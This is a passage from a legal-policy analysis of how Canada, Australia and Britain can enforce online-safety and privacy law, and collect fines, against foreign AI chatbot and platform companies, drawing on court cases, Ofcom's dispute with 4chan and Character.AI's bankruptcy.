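| Violation by an operator, including breach of a duty | C$10 million or 3% |
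| Offence by an operator, summary trial | C$15 million or 4% |
| Offence by an operator, trial on indictment (the more serious procedure) | C$20 million or 5% |
| Refusal by another company to help or give documents to an inspector | C$3 million or 1% on summary trial; C$5 million or 1.5% on indictment |

The 3% limit exceeds C$10 million only for companies with more than about C$333 million in revenue. The bill counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a large company could not reduce its maximum penalty by running a chatbot through a small subsidiary. A small operator without crisis measures could in theory face C$300 million for a 30-day breach, but the Commission would have to consider its ability to pay, and the bill's stated purpose for penalties is compliance rather than punishment. An operator that proves it took due care is not liable.

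An unpaid penalty would become a debt to the Crown. The Commission could certify the amount and register the certificate in the Federal Court, where it would have the same effect as a judgment.

### When the operator has nothing in Canada

These powers should work well against a company with a Canadian office, such as Google or Meta. The Commission could make almost any legal finding against a company with no staff, assets or office in the country, but it could enforce very few of them. It could designate the service, order changes, serve a notice and, if the company didn't respond, register a multimillion-dollar debt without having to prove the violation at a hearing. The certificate would let the Commission seize Canadian assets, but the company would have no assets there to seize.

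The investigative powers have the same weakness. A Canadian warrant gives no authority over an office in California, and an inspector who logged in remotely to a server there would risk breaking the rule against enforcing Canadian law on foreign soil. The power to demand documents from any person is more promising because it could reach a Canadian payment company or web host that holds the operator's records. Violators can be publicly named wherever they are based, although a company that ignores regulators may not care. Undertakings work only if the company is willing to make them.

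Serving documents could be simpler than it was for eSafety, because Cabinet could make regulations on how to serve them and when they count as served. For example, the regulations could make an email to the operator sufficient under Canadian law.

C-34 does not let the Commission order internet providers to block a service, and it does not require a foreign operator to appoint a local representative. The contact person for users need not be in Canada or accept legal papers. The Commission also could not order app stores or search engines to remove a chatbot, since its compliance orders apply only to operators of regulated services. Cabinet could not easily make app stores or search engines regulated services, because the bill excludes sites whose main purpose is selling goods and services or providing search results. The bill's clause on information-sharing agreements covers only federal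 departments and agencies.

C-34 sets a large fine, which is F in the first section's formula for the cost of ignoring a regulator, pF + bV. But if an operator has nothing in Canada, the chance p of collecting that fine stays close to zero, and without a blocking power, so does the chance b of cutting the operator off. Operators of the smallest companion apps, which may have the weakest safeguards, would therefore have the least reason to comply. Parliament could fix this by adding a blocking or delisting power as a last resort, but the amendments MediaPolicy.ca describes mostly concern the age rule, the safety plans and the definition of hate.

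### The main objections

Critics complain that the bill leaves too much to later rules. Geist (2026), a University of Ottawa law professor who supports the idea of a legal duty on platforms, counted 50 key decisions left to cabinet (19) and the Commission (31) in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, the text of his testimony to the committee. The CCLA, a civil liberties association, called the bill "a blank check for federal power". One government MP replied that settling every issue in the bill would take 1,500 pages, which Geist found implausible. A better defence is that chatbots change faster than statutes, and the Commission would have to publish its draft regulations for comment. But the undecided rules for chatbots include the user threshold, the required child protections and any further banned behaviours, so a foreign company cannot yet estimate the cost of complying or judge whether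 operating in Canada would be worthwhile.

The fiercest argument is over the minimum age for social media accounts, which the government intends to set at 16, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. The Commission could exempt networks with adequate safeguards for children. Opponents object that the age rule could start before the Commission is ready to grant exemptions, so millions of adults might have to prove their age to networks that are later exempted. Laidlaw advised MPs to delay the age rule until the Commission can assess safety plans. Geist would drop the ban and restrict young users' access only on platforms that fail set standards. Liberal MPs defend the approach as an "earned exemption". That defence would be more convincing if networks could earn the exemption before the ban began. The bill does not require the age rule to start first.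 Cabinet decides when each provision takes effect and which networks the age rule covers, and a chairperson could exercise all the Commission's powers alone until other members arrive.

The age rule would not apply to stand-alone chatbots. A 14-year-old who lost an Instagram account could still open an account with a companion app, unless the Commission's design rules or the company prevented it.

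The third dispute is over freedom of expression, which the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects, subject to reasonable limits the government can justify. France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a similar social media age law in August, in part because parents had no say, and Geist considers the Canadian version vulnerable too. Justice Centre (2026), a report by a Calgary legal advocacy group, argues that vague duties will push chatbot companies to censor too much. Supporters reply that the bill is not criminal law and does not order companies to delete hate speech. Taylor Owen of McGill University asked MPs whether anyone has a Charter right to receive "amplified information". These replies are stronger for social networks, which rank what other people post, than for chatbots, whose operators must reduce the risk that the system will produce certain content at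 all.

The critics could also object that the chatbot sections lack two of the bill's social media provisions. The bill does not require social media companies to take measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression", and it directs the Commission to consider a company's size and resources when judging whether its measures are adequate. The Commission would have to take freedom of expression into account when writing rules, but the chatbot duties themselves have no equivalent limit. Copying the social media wording into the chatbot sections would answer much of this objection with little loss of safety.

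## When do courts accept that national law binds a foreign platform?

Courts in Australia and Canada have repeatedly applied national law to online companies with no local office. They look at how the company deals with people in the country, such as by selling to them, putting software on their devices or collecting their data. Even if the law applies, a court also needs authority over the company as a party to the case, and it has to decide what to order, which is the step judges are most cautious about.

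### Australia: "carrying on business"

Australian courts presume that an Act of Parliament applies only within Australia unless its wording shows otherwise. The Online Safety Act can cover any service whose material people in Australia can access. When the conduct happened abroad, however, the privacy and consumer statutes require the company to be "carrying on business" in Australia, a phrase neither statute defines.

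Valve, a company based near Seattle, runs the online game store Steam. It had about 2.2 million Australian accounts but no Australian office or staff, and it charged in US dollars. Its terms stated in capital letters that fees were not refundable, although Australian law entitles buyers to a refund in some circumstances. The consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued. Valve argued that it had made the statement in Washington State, where it uploaded the terms.

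In *Valve Corporation v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2017), three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia held that Valve had made its statement about refunds in Australia, where its customers read it. They thought this would usually be true when a foreign company has a relationship with Australian customers and addresses them, even if anyone in the world can open the same page. The consumer law therefore applied to Valve as it would to a shop in Sydney. The Australian refund rights applied even though Valve's contracts had their closest connection with the law of Washington State.

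The judges also found that Valve carried on business in Australia. The ACCC's *Full Federal Court confirms that Valve misled gamers* presents this as the reason the law applied, but the judges said they did not need this finding to decide the case. Valve had customers in Australia and servers there that cost US$1.2 million, and it paid an Australian company tens of thousands of dollars a month to house and power the servers. The High Court refused a further appeal, according to Mondaq's *Game over*, so the A$3 million penalty stood.

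A company with no servers in the country could still argue that its case was different, as Facebook Inc, the American parent company, tried to do after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. About 53 Australians had installed an app that also collected data on some 311,000 of their Facebook friends, and the privacy regulator sued. Facebook Inc said that its Irish subsidiary provided the service to Australians, and that the parent company itself had no staff, customers, contracts or revenue in Australia.

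In *Facebook Inc v Australian Information Commissioner* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia rejected the idea that a company must be physically present in a country to do business there. Facebook Inc processed data for Facebook Ireland. This work included placing cookies (small files that let a site recognize a user) on devices in Australia and running a login system that Australian developers used. Facebook Inc compared this to posting a letter from overseas, but Chief Justice Allsop compared it to a surgeon operating by remote control, who acts both where the surgeon is and where the patient is.

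The ruling does not cover every website that Australians can open. Justice Perram wrote that "there is no one size fits all answer". He saw an obvious difference between a foreign site that sends a page on request and an application that installs and runs code on a user's computer. He also thought a cookie that remembers a login might count for less than one that tracks a user's tastes for advertisers. An older New South Wales case contrasts with Valve. More than 2,000 Australians had signed up and paid by card through a foreign website, but the judge held that soliciting customers online was not enough on its own.

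The Facebook ruling was also preliminary. The judges decided only that the regulator had a good enough case to serve papers abroad and make Facebook Inc answer them. A further appeal, *Facebook Inc v Australian Information Commissioner & Anor*, ended without a ruling in 2023, when the High Court of Australia withdrew permission to appeal because the rules on serving papers abroad had changed. Facebook's owner, Meta, settled the following year, so no trial tested the point. Even so, the government's lawyers, in the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 305* (2022), took the case to mean that a company with no physical presence can carry on business in Australia "in the right circumstances".

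### Canada: "a real and substantial connection"

Canadian courts ask whether a foreign company has a "real and substantial connection" to the place whose law is at issue. The recent cases concern Clearview AI, an American company that copies photographs of faces from public websites and sells police a tool for searching them. Clearview stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020, while four privacy regulators were investigating it. In December 2021 the British Columbia regulator ordered it to stay out of the province's market and to make best efforts to stop collecting the facial data of people there and delete what it had already collected.

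In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia rejected Clearview's argument that the province's privacy law could not bind it. Justice Iyer examined the relationship among the province, the company and the subject of the law, then asked whether applying the law would be fair to the company and respect other jurisdictions.

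Jurisdiction over Clearview for the period before July 2020 was easy to establish because the company had done business in the province by marketing its service to organizations there, some of which used it on free trials. The regulator's orders still bound Clearview after it left because they could be based on what it had done while it was there. This matters for any chatbot company that withdraws during an investigation.

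After July 2020 Clearview had no customers in British Columbia but kept collecting faces from everywhere. In court, it relied on a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada decision about music downloads, which considered the locations of the content provider, server, intermediaries and end user. Justice Iyer thought those factors had lost much of their relevance as the internet developed. Clearview had 30 billion images by 2023 and said it could not stop its software from collecting data in the province, so she reasoned that access to British Columbia, like access to everywhere else, was essential to its business. If the law did not apply, any company that gathered personal data with a worldwide search tool would be immune from local privacy law.

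Clearview warned that if the law bound it, the law would also bind any company whose website a British Columbian happened to visit. Justice Iyer replied that the case was about systematic collection for profit, and she did not decide that hypothetical. She also accepted that several jurisdictions may regulate the same conduct.

In Alberta, Justice Feasby had reached a similar result in 2025. He relied on Clearview's past business in the province and its copying of data from websites hosted there, according to Canadian Lawyer. He also said that Alberta's law covers the handling of an Alberta resident's data wholly outside Canada. Sookman (2025), in *Internet jurisdiction in Clearview AI case analysis*, questioned whether a provincial law can reach matters unconnected to the province. The objection is a good one, but the ruling does not depend on Feasby's remark about data handled outside Canada,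 since Clearview had done business in Alberta and collected data there. Feasby also held, in Clearview's favour, that parts of the Alberta law breached the Charter's protection of free expression.

Neither dispute had clearly ended by late 2026. *Judicial Reviews* (2021), a case list kept by Alberta's privacy regulator, the OIPC, showed an appeal set for 9 October 2026. In the British Columbia case, Clearview asked for permission to appeal in April, and the Supreme Court of Canada docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed no decision by early June. The outcomes matter to chatbot companies because they also train their models on text and images copied from the web. After the Alberta ruling, Scassa made that link in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*.

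The connection test limits provinces more strictly than Ottawa. The constitution confines provincial laws to matters sufficiently connected to the province, whereas the federal Parliament can legislate for conduct abroad. Courts therefore use the test mainly to work out how far Parliament meant a federal statute to reach. In *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017), for example, the Federal Court applied the federal privacy law to a man in Romania who republished Canadian court decisions and charged people to remove their names. He had no office or server in Canada, but his material came from Canada and concerned Canadians. Bill C-34 should raise even less doubt, because it expressly covers chatbots that the public in Canada can access.

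Whether a national law binds a foreign company depends heavily on the law's wording, as Clearview's British case shows. British data protection law can bind a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in Britain. Clearview told the Court of Appeal in London that its technology does not monitor behaviour, and that an order to delete its data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The court heard the case from 19 to 21 October. The campaign group Privacy International argued that working for foreign police does not exempt a company from the law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The provider of a companion chatbot that remembers what users say about their moods would find it harder to deny monitoring behaviour.

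### Worldwide orders and national ones

The best-known worldwide order came from a trade dispute. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused its former distributor, Datalink, of passing off Equustek's products as its own. Datalink ignored court orders and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google took hundreds of Datalink's pages out of its Canadian search results, but Datalink put up new ones. A British Columbia judge then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide.

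The Supreme Court of Canada upheld that order 7–2 in *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017). The majority reasoned that most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, and that even Canadians could find its sites through other versions of Google. "The Internet has no borders — its natural habitat is global," it wrote. Google could ask the British Columbia courts to change the order, the majority added, if obeying it would break another country's law. The two dissenting judges objected that the order was permanent in practice, had not been shown to work, and bound a company that had done nothing wrong.

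Google went to a federal court in California, which in November 2017 barred Equustek from enforcing the order in the United States. Equustek did not defend the case. The court relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. Google then asked the British Columbia court to lift the worldwide part of the order. That court refused in 2018 because the American court had not found that obeying the order would break US law, only that nobody could force Google to obey it there. The order still had force because Google does business in Canada and could be punished there for contempt.

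In the X Corp case, Justice Kennett took a narrower view of Australian law. The Online Safety Act required X Corp to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the stabbing video. Hiding it worldwide would have been the surest way to keep it from Australians, including those using VPNs, but he did not think that made it a reasonable step. A notice requiring this would let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see. He read the Act in light of comity, the respect that countries owe to each other's authority, and concluded that Parliament had not meant to require worldwide removal. eSafety dropped the case in June 2024, so the ruling remains a single judge's view from early in the proceedings.

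The two courts differed partly because the material differed. The Canadian majority thought most countries would treat the sale of pirated goods as wrong, so a worldwide order was unlikely to offend anyone. The stabbing footage was news, and Americans had a constitutional right to see it. Chatbot disputes could resemble either case. Almost every country bans sexual images of children, but a chatbot's affectionate messages to an adult are probably lawful in most places.

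An order limited to a country's own users avoids most conflicts with other countries' laws and courts. People abroad keep whatever access their own law allows, the provider can usually comply without breaking the law in its home country, and foreign courts have less reason to interfere. Such an order is less effective, however, because a VPN can get around a national block, including for the teenagers many of these rules are meant to protect.

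Limiting an order to users in one country weakens it less for a chatbot than for a viral video. Copies of a video spread back into the country from users abroad, but the harm from a private conversation falls mostly on the person having it. An order to check the ages of Australian users, or to connect suicidal users in Canada to a local crisis line, can be almost fully effective without affecting anyone else. Character.AI already applies different rules in Australia.

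Data and training are harder to divide by country. Clearview said it could not separate British Columbians from other people, although it had agreed in an American lawsuit to take steps to stop collecting the faces of Illinois residents and to block searches of those it already had. The British Columbia order required "best efforts" partly because of this difficulty. Complying could mean changing software on American servers, but only to protect people in one province. The court found this reasonable and noted that Clearview had never explained why it could not do for British Columbia what it had done for Illinois. Regulators could use the same argument against a chatbot company that has already made a change for a larger market.

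### Where private claims go

Most platforms' terms of use require users to sue in the company's home courts or go to a private arbitrator, an obstacle that regulators do not face. Deborah Douez, a British Columbian, sued Facebook for using her name and picture in advertisements without her consent. Facebook's terms sent all disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California.

In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada voted four to three to let a user's privacy claim go ahead in British Columbia, although Facebook's terms required disputes to be heard in California. Canadian courts enforce such a clause if it is valid and covers the dispute, unless the user shows "strong cause" not to. Three of the four majority judges found strong cause because users could not negotiate the terms, the claim concerned privacy rights under a British Columbia statute, and it was easier for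 Facebook to produce its records in Canada than for Douez to litigate in California. The fourth, Justice Abella, would have struck out the clause itself. The three dissenters thought that companies and courts need certainty, and that nothing in the case was unusual enough to override the contract. Because the majority was so narrow, a user with an ordinary claim over a paid subscription could fail where Douez succeeded.

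The same court later refused to enforce an arbitration clause in *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), because a driver would have had to pay about US$14,500 to start a case in the Netherlands. Australia's High Court reached a similar result in *Karpik v Carnival plc* (2023), which arose from a COVID-19 outbreak on a cruise ship. A Canadian passenger had booked on terms that required him to sue in the United States and barred class actions. The High Court held that the class action ban was unfair under Australian consumer law, which applied because Carnival carried on business in Australia, and let his claim stay in the Australian class action.

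A court also needs a basis for hearing a case against a foreign defendant. Carrying on business in a province can be one, but in 2012 the Supreme Court of Canada said this normally takes some actual presence there, not just a website that people in the province can open. A claimant can rely instead on a wrong committed in the province. Recent British Columbia cases are more generous to people suing online businesses, but they have limits. According to *Connections Matter* (2026), a summary by the law firm Blakes, the Court of Appeal held in *Airbnb, Inc. v. Ware* that a claim against a foreign company cannot rest only on its relationship to other defendants or on side activities. People suing a chatbot maker should therefore connect each company they name to the harm, even when the companies belong to the same group.

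Claimants may not want to sue in a local court, as the Tumbler Ridge shooting claims show. A wounded child's family first sued OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in March 2026. In April, families of several victims sued the company in San Francisco, where it is based. People who never signed up to ChatGPT have not agreed to its terms, so a clause in those terms should not decide where they sue.

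California has practical advantages for them. British Columbia's law on wrongful death does not compensate parents for grief, and Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. The Supreme Court of Canada set the cap at C$100,000 in 1978, and it rises with inflation. California juries can award far more. The evidence about why OpenAI did not call the police is mostly in San Francisco, and a California judgment could be enforced against OpenAI's assets without going through a second court. The main risk is that OpenAI asks the court to decline the case, arguing that Canada is a much more convenient place to hear it. That argument has some weight because the shooting, the police and most of the victims' witnesses are in British Columbia.

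### Two chatbot companies

Suppose an American company with no office abroad sells monthly subscriptions to its companion app, charging Australians in Australian dollars and Canadians in Canadian dollars. Australian online safety law covers the app because Australians can use it. If the sales page misleads Australian customers about safety, *Valve* suggests that the company misled them in Australia. The company probably also carries on business there, since Valve did so while charging in US dollars, and local prices are further evidence that a company is seeking Australian customers. Its best counterargument would be the New South Wales ruling on online solicitation, but that argument would be weaker if the app runs code on users' phones and sends them messages every day. In Canada, selling the subscriptions is plainly doing business, so the connection test should be easy to meet.

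A rival might offer only a free chatbot, in English, to anyone in the world. The Online Safety Act would treat it no differently, and C-34 could cover it too. Whether privacy law would apply is less certain. Facebook's users also paid nothing, and the Australian judges looked to the information the company gathered as the source of its profit. Clearview's free trials counted as business in British Columbia. A company that keeps its free chatbot's conversations to train models or sell advertising looks much like Facebook and Clearview.

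The hardest case is a free website that shows no advertising, installs no app, keeps no conversations and has never sought local users. An Australian court could well find that its provider does not carry on business in Australia, and the British Columbia judges expressly left a similar question open. The provider would have a serious argument against privacy and consumer claims, but almost none against a safety statute that applies wherever local people can use the service.

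## Can a fine be collected from a company with no local assets?

A regulator can usually collect the fine only if the company chooses to pay. It can turn an unpaid fine into a court judgment at home, but with no local assets to seize, it needs help from a court in the company's own country, and courts have long refused to give that help.

### Why courts do not collect another country's fines

The US Supreme Court stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The reason is close to the one in *Hape*. A fine is an exercise of state power, and a California judge who collected one for Australia would let Australia use that power in California. The judge would also have to choose which foreign laws deserve help. A court that had collected a child-safety fine for Britain would find it awkward to refuse to collect another government's fine on a newspaper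 for insulting its president.

Private damages are different from fines because they compensate someone. In the late 1800s, a creditor named Huntington won a New York judgment for about US$100,000 against a company director named Attrill, under a law that made directors liable for company debts if they signed false statements. When Huntington tried to collect in Maryland and Ontario, Attrill argued that the judgment was a punishment. The US Supreme Court and the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, both rejected this argument because the money went to a creditor rather than the state.

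Canada and Australia apply similar rules to other governments. In 1963 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce an American tax judgment against a debtor in British Columbia. But in 2004 the New South Wales Court of Appeal let an American receiver sue in Sydney for the proceeds of a credit card fraud. A US regulator had brought the original case, but the money was for the victims. A regulator that can choose between a fine and refunds for users therefore has a better chance of collecting the refunds abroad.

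California and most other US states have statutes that require courts to recognize foreign money judgments, except fines and penalties. An Australian who won damages under the new duty of care could therefore ask a California court to enforce the judgment, but eSafety could not do the same with a civil penalty. The court might still refuse, because American courts can reject judgments that offend public policy, as they have with British libel judgments. A chatbot company would argue that its chatbot's output is also protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument from Character.AI at an early stage of a lawsuit, which the company later settled.

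Governments can agree to waive the rule against enforcing foreign penalties. Australia and New Zealand enforce many of each other's civil penalties under a 2008 agreement, but neither Australia nor Canada has a similar general agreement with the United States.

### Ofcom's fines on 4chan

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, has fined 4chan, an anonymous American message board, several times, and 4chan has refused to pay. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records a £20,000 fine in October 2025 for ignoring two requests for information. On 19 March 2026 Ofcom fined the site another £520,000: £450,000 for showing pornography without age checks, £50,000 for having no proper risk assessment and £20,000 for inadequate terms of service. Daily penalties added £6,000 to the first fine and could add up to £48,000 to the March fines.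 When Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000 in July, the site's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

On 27 August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already asked a federal court in Washington to declare in effect that Ofcom could not enforce the Online Safety Act against them (Inside Global Tech, *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability*, 2025). Ofcom replied that it was immune as a foreign state entity (MLex, *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says*, 2025).

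The court dismissed the case in 2026, but its opinion still helped 4chan. The court noted that 4chan had no presence abroad, so Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where courts "are not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments". The passage appears in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), an account by 4chan's own lawyer. The remark was not needed to decide the case and does not bind other judges, but it follows the traditional rule, so Ofcom has little reason to expect a more favorable ruling from other US courts.

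In October 2026 Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point where "we won't be able to recover that money". According to *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), a blog post relaying a report by the political website Guido Fawkes, companies had paid two of the eleven fines Ofcom had issued under the Act, four of the sites had geo-blocked Britain, and three were running unchanged.

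Those figures show that an unpaid fine can still have an effect. A geo-block keeps most British children off a site, which is much of the law's purpose. In September a pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000 (Ofcom, 2026). By Byrne's count, about 200 American platforms received orders from Ofcom and only four refused, all of them Byrne's clients. The count may miss companies that silently ignored their orders, but it suggests that open defiance is rare.

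Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) describes hiring private specialists abroad to trace people and property when a company has no British assets. Some providers have incorporated in places where the company register contains little information. Ofcom can't ask a court to block a site for an unpaid fine alone. The provider must still be breaking its safety duties, so one that fixes the problem can leave the fine unpaid and keep its British users.

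Even a local office does not guarantee quick payment. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, has imposed about €4.5 billion in privacy fines and collected barely €20 million, or 0.4%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Those fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and companies appeal. But if Ireland wins, it will have assets to seize, unlike a country where the company has none.

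### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, the facial recognition company, has fines from five European regulators.

| Country | When | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Early 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 and May 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

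The euro fines come to €95.7 million, and no regulator has announced collecting any of it. Clearview is still fighting the British fine in court. The Dutch regulator also threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable and did not file an objection, so the regulator says it can no longer appeal. The Dutch fine still cannot be collected. In the Czech article *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová calls the company a test of European privacy enforcement that is going badly.

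Americans who sued Clearview at home did much better. In 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a class action settlement that gave them a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated US$51.75 million. The court had jurisdiction over Clearview, and the plaintiffs were seeking compensation rather than a fine.

In 2021 Australia's privacy regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and delete those it had, but it never fined the company. Clearview appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2023. In August 2024 the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that further action was not warranted, citing the investigations and lawsuits Clearview faced elsewhere. The order still stands. Kind's decision made sense given the regulator's small budget, but it also showed other foreign companies that an Australian regulator may give up on enforcing an order.

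### Representatives, directors and local revenue

One remedy is to make foreign providers appoint a local representative. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires this of foreign AI companies that pass any of several thresholds, such as a million daily users in Korea. The representative deals with the government on matters such as safety reports, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own. However, the maximum fine for not appointing one is 30 million won, about US$20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year on fines. The thresholds also leave out the smallest companion apps.

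A representative solves the problem of serving papers, but helps with collecting a fine only if the representative must pay it. An English court held in 2021 that a representative under European privacy law is not liable for the company's breaches. The EU's Digital Services Act does let regulators hold the representative liable. Few firms would accept that risk for a companion app with no money unless the app paid a deposit first. A company that ignores fines can also ignore the duty to appoint a representative. Italy ordered Clearview to name one in 2022, with no visible effect.

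Holding individuals liable may work better than fining the company, because they may care more about the penalty. After fining Clearview, the Dutch regulator said it would investigate whether it could fine the company's directors. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a senior manager named to Ofcom commits a crime by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the company answers Ofcom's demands for information. American courts would probably not extradite someone for that, because extradition generally requires conduct that is a crime in both countries, but the manager might have to avoid Britain. In August 2024, French police conducting a criminal investigation arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, when he travelled to the Paris area. A month later, Telegram said it would give the authorities data on users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests.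 Using criminal law this way against the founder of a seven-person chatbot company would be hard to defend unless the harm was grave.

A state can also take money that local businesses owe the provider. Brazil did this in 2024, when its Supreme Court took funds from the accounts of X and the satellite company Starlink to cover X's fines. In Australia and Canada, a regulator with a court judgment could ask for an order that an advertiser or app store pay it instead of the provider. The order works only if the company that owes the money is under the court's jurisdiction. If an app store's American parent pays the provider, the local subsidiary may owe it nothing. The provider can also stop selling in the country after the first payment is diverted, so the regulator may collect only a month or two of revenue.

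### TikTok's Canadian offices

Canada nearly gave up some of its leverage over TikTok. In November 2024, after a national security review, the government ordered TikTok to wind up its Canadian company, which had offices in Toronto and Vancouver. It did not block the app, which about 14 million Canadians used. The order would have removed the staff, bank accounts and contracts that Canadian authorities could reach. Michael Geist was among those who warned that it would make TikTok harder to hold to account.

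TikTok challenged the order in court and kept its offices open in the meantime. In January 2026 the Federal Court set the order aside and sent the case back to the minister. After a second review, the government let the company stay, subject to binding commitments on data security and children. Those commitments are easier to enforce because TikTok still has a Canadian company that can be taken to court. The order may have had a good security reason, but it would have made safety fines harder to collect and left the app just as available.

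### When the provider goes bankrupt

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. This US procedure lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. The company's statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs but said the business was unsustainable even without them. The company was losing US$8–9 million a month by August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

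At the company's auction in December, a new firm called Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than US$32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and Disney agreed to pay US$20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

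Bankruptcy stops a regulator from collecting a fine. Under US law, a regulator, even a foreign one, can generally continue its case and have the size of the fine decided, but it must then file a claim alongside the other creditors. Government bodies have at least 180 days from the bankruptcy filing to do this, which in this case runs to about 10 April 2027. The other creditors could object that American courts don't enforce foreign penalties at all.

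Second, there may be no money left to pay the fine. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than US$50 million. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), the winning bid for the app included US$24.7 million in cash. Disney's payment brings the total to about US$45 million, before lawyers' and bankers' fees. If the company ends in liquidation, fines that do not compensate anyone rank behind ordinary debts.

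Third, the buyer can leave old liabilities behind. The company sought to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). X Corp was bound by eSafety's notice to Twitter because it had merged with Twitter and taken on its obligations. Smirks and Pangs is buying assets instead, so a foreign regulator probably could not make it pay a fine imposed on Character.AI. An order or undertaking that named only the old company might not bind the buyer either.

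American regulators have struggled too. Forty states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale rules, but the judge indicated that he would overrule them (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). In November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale itself because it would hand over the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Chat Sale*). The company has since said that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, a concession that the states' pressure may have helped bring about.

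Safety duties survive a change of owner better than fines do. Whoever runs Character.AI in 2027 will have to follow Australia's age-check rules if it serves Australians, whatever the court in Delaware decides about old debts. But eSafety would have to identify the new owner, serve legal papers on it and gather evidence again.

### What a fine is worth to the company

Character.AI's revenue peaked at US$5.3 million a month, or less than US$64 million a year, so the company was never large enough for the percentage ceilings to matter. Those ceilings exceed the fixed ones only above about C$333 million in revenue in Canada and A$2.18 billion in Australia (assuming Australia kept its fixed sum for smaller companies). Meta is challenging Ofcom's use of worldwide revenue, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*, because the formula matters to a company that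 has to pay.

In the first section's algebra, ignoring a regulator cost about pF + bV. That assumed the regulator would certainly impose a fine. If the chance of a fine is q, the expected cost of the fine becomes qpF. The table applies this to two invented companies for one year under the Australian ceilings. All the inputs are assumptions:

- The large provider earns A$50 billion worldwide and A$1 billion in Australia, where it has an office. Complying would cost it A$50 million a year.
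- The small companion app earns A$20 million worldwide and A$400,000 in Australia. Complying would cost it A$300,000 a year, and creditors could take at most A$5 million from it.
- A "typical" fine is 3% of the maximum, roughly the share of Ofcom's £18 million limit that 4chan received in March.

| Scenario | Chance of a fine (q) | Chance of paying (p) | Amount at stake | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
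| Large provider, typical fine | 20% | 95% | A$75 million | A$14 million |
| Large provider, maximum fine | 20% | 95% | A$2.5 billion | A$475 million |
| Small app, no local assets, typical fine | 20% | 1% | A$3.3 million | A$6,600 |
| Small app, no local assets, certain fine | 100% | 1% | A$3.3 million | A$33,000 |
| Small app, no local assets, maximum fine | 20% | 1% | A$5 million | A$10,000 |
| Small app, assets within reach, typical fine | 20% | 50% | A$3.3 million | A$330,000 |

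On these numbers, a typical fine would not make even the large provider comply, since A$14 million is well below A$50 million. The fine would have to reach about A$263 million, a tenth of the maximum. Under the government's original A$109.2 million ceiling, the expected cost would have been at most A$21 million, so the change to 5% could make a difference if eSafety and the courts are willing to use the higher limit. X Corp's A$650,000 penalty in Australia was far smaller. But large companies often comply for other reasons, such as reputation and the risk of repeated cases.

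For the small app, raising the fine to the maximum adds only A$3,400 to the expected cost of ignoring the rules, because the company can't lose more than it has. Raising the chance of collection from 1% to 50% adds more than A$320,000, which makes complying slightly cheaper. Canada's C$10 million maximum fine would give much the same result, since it is also more than the company could pay.

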